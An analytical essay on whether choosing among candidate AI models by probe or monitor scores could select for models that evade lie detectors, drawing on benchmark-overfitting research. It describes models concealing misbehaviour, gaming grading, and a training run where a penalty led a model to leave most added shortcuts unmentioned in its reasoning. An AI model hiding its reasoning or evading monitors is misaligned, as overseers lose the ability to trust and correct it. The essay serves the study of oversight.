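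Douglas lists gradient descent as selective, but commenters on the essay disagreed about whether it is. One pointed out that selection normally removes some members of a varied population, whereas gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. They added that evolution strategies and gradient descent seem to change language models in different ways, which would be odd if they were the same process. Another replied that the two are alike "with a squint", since both make small local changes with little or no foresight, and gradient descent can be seen as choosing among all the possible next steps. On that account, they differ mainly in how they generate options and choose among them. A third suggested that training might select among circuits already present in a network's random starting weights, but someone else disputed this.

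The answer does not affect the eight-candidate case, because that case has a varied pool and discards most of it. But the case is not purely selective. Douglas classes dog breeding as a mixture because only the breeders plan. Choosing among AI models involves planning by researchers and possibly by the models as well.

That last possibility matters because, according to Douglas, selection tends to produce things that work poorly outside the conditions that shaped them, while a predictive optimiser can pursue its goal in new situations. Ofria's first programs had this weakness of selection, since they stopped only for one fixed set of inputs. Similarly, if concealment arose purely through selection with one probe, a held-out detector of a different kind would have a good chance of exposing it. A model that could predict how its developers would test it might adapt to the held-out detector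 too. None of the four biological and digital cases involves concealment that relies on such prediction, and a model capable of it would have acquired the ability mainly from its training, not from the developer's choices among candidates.

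## Repeated selection in practice: benchmarks and AI developers

Machine learning researchers have long used coarse selection. They train models, score them on a shared benchmark, publish the best ones, and build their next models on the winning methods. The loss normally doesn't include the benchmark score, but over the years the score influences thousands of decisions. If choosing by a score gradually makes it meaningless, popular benchmarks are a good place to look for the effect.

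### How a reused test leaks

A test set, or holdout, is a group of examples that researchers keep out of training. A model's accuracy on it is a fair estimate of its accuracy in general, as long as nothing about the model depends on those examples. That condition fails once someone changes the model in response to the result.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated how much reusing a holdout set can inflate a classifier's score. They generated 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for the holdout. Each example had 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The simulated analyst kept only variables that seemed to predict the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier by majority vote. It scored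 over 63% on the holdout.

Those 13 extra points come from many small chance correlations. The analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label exceeded one standard deviation of chance variation in both sets, and about 500 of the 10,000 variables do so by accident. Their correlation with the holdout labels averages about 0.015. Added together, they shift the prediction towards the right answer by 7.6 units, against random variation with a standard deviation of 22.4. A shift of 0.34 standard deviations gives the right answer 63% of the time. The analyst used the holdout only to keep or discard variables, much as a developer uses a probe to keep or discard models.

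Dwork and colleagues also show how to limit the damage by counting bits. If the analyst has received k bits of feedback from the holdout, that feedback can have led to at most 2ᵏ different models. So if β is the chance of a misleading score for a model chosen without looking at the holdout,

P(misleading score) ≤ 2ᵏβ

A developer might use n questions to measure what share of a model's answers a probe flags. A standard bound then puts β at 2·exp(−2τ²n), where τ is the largest error the developer will accept. Choosing among eight models ten times reveals at most 30 bits of information about the test. To be 95% sure that the error is below five percentage points, the developer would need about 740 questions for a single model, but about 4,900 after ten rounds of selection. With only 200 questions, the developer could be 95% sure only that the error after ten rounds is below about 25 points.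 These are worst-case figures, but they assume that the developer learned nothing from the test except which model won each round.

One remedy is to give entrants less information about their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With k submissions and n test examples, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n). On the Ladder, it grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n, so even a huge number of submissions adds little error.

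A developer could use the same rule to choose models. In the version that sets its own margin, a new model has to win by more than s/√n, where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question difference between the two models. If a candidate and the previous winner get different results on 10% of 200 questions, the probe would have to flag the candidate at least five fewer times for the candidate to replace the winner. Blum and Hardt suggest that this may also explain why reusing a test often does little harm, since researchers who only check whether a new model is clearly better than the last already follow something like the Ladder.

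### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years. They followed the original methods for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could, and collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every model they tested did worse on the new images.

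| Benchmark and model | Original test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet: PNASNet (best on the original test) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet (best on the original test) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

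The pattern across models suggests that the drops did not come from years of tuning to the same test. If they had, later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning, but they generally lost less. Each percentage point gained on the original test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and found that using only the easiest images they had collected almost exactly recovered the original ImageNet accuracies.

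The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) interprets the same drop as evidence that researchers had overfitted their design choices to the test set. This interpretation assumes that the old and new images are samples from the same distribution, which Recht and colleagues came to doubt. It also does not explain why the most heavily tuned models had the smallest drops.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) used existing data from 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Each competition had at least 1,000 submissions, and one had more than 35,000. Kaggle splits each test set in two at random. Entrants see their scores on the public half throughout the competition, while the private half decides the final ranking. The study compared the two scores and found that, even among the best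 submissions, any overfitting usually amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy. Gaps too large to be chance were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, which suggests some overfitting.

The exceptions matter more to a developer testing for misbehaviour. One competition had a public test set of only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from just seven people. A lie test with 1,000 questions based on five scenarios could have the same weakness, because a candidate that happens to behave well in one scenario would pass 200 questions at once.

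Similarity between models may also have protected these benchmarks. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make highly similar predictions, and that this allows a test set to be reused more times before models overfit to it. Eight candidates trained from the same predecessor would probably be similar too, so the questions used to test them should stay useful for longer than the worst-case bounds suggest.

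### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard is less reassuring. Visitors compare two anonymous language models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many private variants and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories.

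To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or groups between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, a gap at which the higher-scoring version would win about 55% of direct comparisons. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had complained that they appeared in too few votes, but the researchers' motives don't affect the result for identical copies.

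The scores of the identical copies were accurate to within about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. If all 27 of Meta's variants had been equally good and measured with this error, the top scorer would have landed about 20 points above its true level on average, by chance. Kaggle's entrants made far more attempts, but many of its test sets were very large, and at the end the public score was replaced by a private one that nobody had used to choose between submissions.

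Training on the leaderboard's data had a larger effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in fine-tuning from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. This is a gain of roughly 200 points on the Arena's scale. The comparison is rough, but it fits the pattern that changing what a model learns can raise a score far more than choosing among a few finished versions.

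### Why a misbehaviour detector differs from an accuracy test

ImageNet provides a label for each photograph, so a model's answers can be checked directly. If a model labels new photographs correctly, it has learned to recognise what is in them, whatever its internals look like. A probe has to infer whether a model is lying, which adds a source of error that did not arise in the benchmark studies.

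Let M be how often a model really misbehaves, D how often a detector would flag it on an unlimited supply of fresh questions, and S how often the detector flags it on the questions used for selection. The amount of misbehaviour that the score misses is then

M − S = (M − D) + (D − S)

On the second bracket, the ImageNet and Kaggle results suggest that D and S stay close even after many rounds if the set of questions is large and varied, so lucky passes should be manageable. The results provide no evidence about the first bracket, because a representation shift or purpose-built concealment lowers D and S together. A developer could write many new questions without noticing either problem.

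Roelofs and colleagues concluded that Kaggle entrants found it easier to make real progress than to overfit. Whether this also holds for detectors depends on whether candidates differ more in honesty or in readability. The earlier example showed that differences in honesty can shrink relative to differences in readability once nearly all candidates are honest.

The Arena resembles the developer's case more than ImageNet does, because Arena voters, like developers, judge answers without an answer key. A developer can win votes with features that people like but that don't make a model better at its job. Singh and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to the Arena rather than improvement in general quality. This can happen without the model concealing anything, as long as voters reward something slightly different from quality and developers keep selecting for what voters reward.

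### What developers disclose about their choices

Developers already routinely choose among finished models. According to Singh and colleagues, they typically finish development with several variants, each better at different tasks, and a strong result on one leaderboard can sway their choice. Outsiders who collected Arena votes produced the counts of private variants, but those counts don't measure how many candidates a company compared on tests for lying or cheating.

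Models still appear on the leaderboard under other names. According to *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, Google confirmed that a model listed on it in September 2026 as "3.8 Flash" was its upcoming flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. This case involved only one model, so it is evidence of anonymous testing but not of choosing the best of many.

Interpretability had a minor role at the start of 2026. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda wrote that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention it in system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models' abilities and risks. He considered its use there "experimental and non-load-bearing", and said he did not trust any existing lie detector. If he was right, few decisions about which model to release can have depended on a probe, so selection had had little opportunity to make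 probes unreliable.

This could change quickly, because selection is easy to set up. Nanda expected companies to avoid using internals in training unless the gains were large, because they would have to alter complicated and expensive systems. A commenter disagreed and estimated that adding a probe to reinforcement learning would take a few days. Running a probe on eight finished models requires no changes to the training system.

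Evidence from internals might influence small decisions before large ones. Redwood Research argues that a suspicious probe result is unlikely to convince a company to do something drastic, such as withdrawing a model, unless people can also see bad behaviour. But staff who believe the result could still prefer one checkpoint to another or drop a dataset from the next training recipe. These choices take little effort and need no public justification, and they could add up to many rounds of selection without anyone calling them that.

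Later reports include more tests whose results could inform such decisions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model for cheating, overreach and deliberate underperformance. An accompanying post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring when tests tempted it to, but occasionally tried to game its grading during training. Such a finding gives a developer an obvious reason to change how it trains the next model. In one public example, OpenAI repaired training tasks after a monitor flagged cheating, so the monitor's findings changed what later models learn from.

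### Telling a fixed problem from a lost signal

Some researchers see this kind of repair as ordinary engineering. In one online exchange, a participant argued that if models learn to game a detection tool, researchers can keep trying until they find more robust ones. Another replied that researchers mostly won't know whether they have made progress or only removed the signal, and called this inability to iterate the central difficulty of the problem. The first participant agreed that such work is tricky and needs constant suspicion, but said that other safeguards could help and that few people accept this work as the core of alignment.

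They agreed that iteration was possible and that a falling score was not enough to show success, but disagreed about how often researchers would fool themselves. A simple calculation shows why the rate matters. Suppose a developer accepts ten recipe changes because each one lowered a probe's score. If one in five such changes works by making the model harder to read, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten did so. If the figure is one in 20, the chance is still 40%. The developer can't tell from the score which changes these were, because it fell each time.

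If researchers plant a fault in a model, such as the harmless quirk suggested earlier for measuring readability, they can check whether a change removed the fault or only stopped the probe from finding it. This check doesn't work for misalignment that nobody planted, because researchers have no known answer to compare the probe's result against.

A commenter in another discussion went further and described machine learning research as a kind of genetic algorithm, in which methods compete and successful ones spread. Interpretability could then fail without any single developer noticing. Researchers would adopt the models and tools that produce clear-looking results and would not study whatever the tools could not detect. This is speculative, but a company cannot avoid this form of selection by being careful with its own candidates. If a published recipe makes models look honest on popular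 probes, other companies will copy it, and any loss of readability it causes will spread to their models.

A reader of Redwood Research's proposal to iterate against detectors asked whether iterating differs from optimising. The two differ in degree. People who try ten training recipes apply far less optimisation pressure than gradient descent does, though each attempt has more effect because people can anticipate what is likely to work.

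### When AI systems run the rounds

One of the main reasons to expect little from selection is that it runs for few rounds, but automation could increase the number. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its AI agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. This figure doesn't measure how many rounds of selection agents could run, and each round would still need computing power to train its candidates. But agents that can set up a training run, score the result and propose the next recipe could run far more rounds on small models than people would have the patience for.

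An automated system that runs 1,000 rounds with eight candidates in each could apply up to 3,000 bits of selection, compared with 30 for ten rounds. By the formula from Dwork and colleagues, guaranteeing the final score to within five points would then take more than 400,000 test questions, up from 4,900. A property found in one candidate in a million would have a 0.8% chance of appearing among the 8,000 candidates, a hundred times its chance among 80. A lack of rounds would also no longer rule out the three-part concealment in the earlier example, which took about 140 rounds to assemble on generous assumptions about inheritance.

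Thousands of complete training runs would be too expensive with large models, so a developer would probably search with small ones and apply the selected training recipe to a large one. Any loss of readability in the large model's internals would then have to come from the recipe, which may not work the same way at a larger scale.

The hidden benchmark in Anthropic's automated search for training methods serves the same purpose as Kaggle's private test set, and it stays useful only while it has little influence on the search. If staff repeatedly check the hidden score and restart searches that did badly, they pass information about the benchmark to later searches. A Ladder-style rule would slow this leak by releasing a hidden score only when the search appears to have made a clear improvement.

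Companies also differ in how much automation has changed their research. Google's report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, with people still involved even where parts of the work are automated. The number of rounds may therefore vary a great deal between developers.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

Google's report also includes a recent example in which a score did affect the weights. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

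If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. A monitor reading the reasoning could still have caught the other 64%, so the signal had weakened but not disappeared. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

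This experiment trained a model against a detector, and the penalty adjusted the model's weights throughout the run. It isn't evidence that choosing among models would have the same effect, and it concerns written text rather than activations. The figures also don't show whether the model learned to conceal its shortcuts or simply stopped using certain words.

But the two runs do show how selection could favor a behavior that arose by accident in training. Suppose a developer who did not know about the mistake had compared the final models from both runs, using a monitor that looked for admissions of cheating in the reasoning. The model from the faulty run would probably have looked better because it admitted to less. One bit of selection would then have been enough to choose a model that took many of its shortcuts silently, though the silence would have come from the training mistake rather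 than from selection. If the developer had reused the recipe, they would have reused the faulty penalty too.

### What would reveal evasion caused by selection

None of the experiments, competitions and company accounts closest to the eight-candidate case documents a language model that came to evade a detector through selection alone. Ofria's digital organisms are still the clearest example of filtering producing any kind of evasion. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen in language models, because an outsider who sees only the released model can't tell which models it was chosen over, or by what test.

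Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish the score of every variant, forbid companies from withdrawing results, and limit each company to a small number of private variants, such as three at a time. Developers who use detectors to choose between candidates could similarly report every candidate they scored, which detectors influenced each choice, and whether the next round reused the winner's weights or only its recipe. Readers could then use the number of candidates and the spread of their scores to estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck. Results from a detector that had influenced none of the choices would help them interpret the rest of the lead.

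Rejected candidates would be an especially useful comparison group because they had similar training to the model selected in their round but less favourable detector results. A developer could run the earlier readability check, which uses lies that models are instructed to tell, on all eight models. If selection favours models that are hard to read, the selected models should be harder to read than the ones rejected in the same round.

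With the invented variances used earlier, in which readability accounts for a tenth of the variation in a probe's score, the winner would on average be 0.45 standard deviations less readable than its group. Even with perfect measurements of readability, this difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors over ten rounds, and reaching a clear result of three standard errors would take about 36. A single developer may not have enough rounds to notice a weak effect, but several could pool their results. The comparison would need no new training runs if they had kept the models they rejected.
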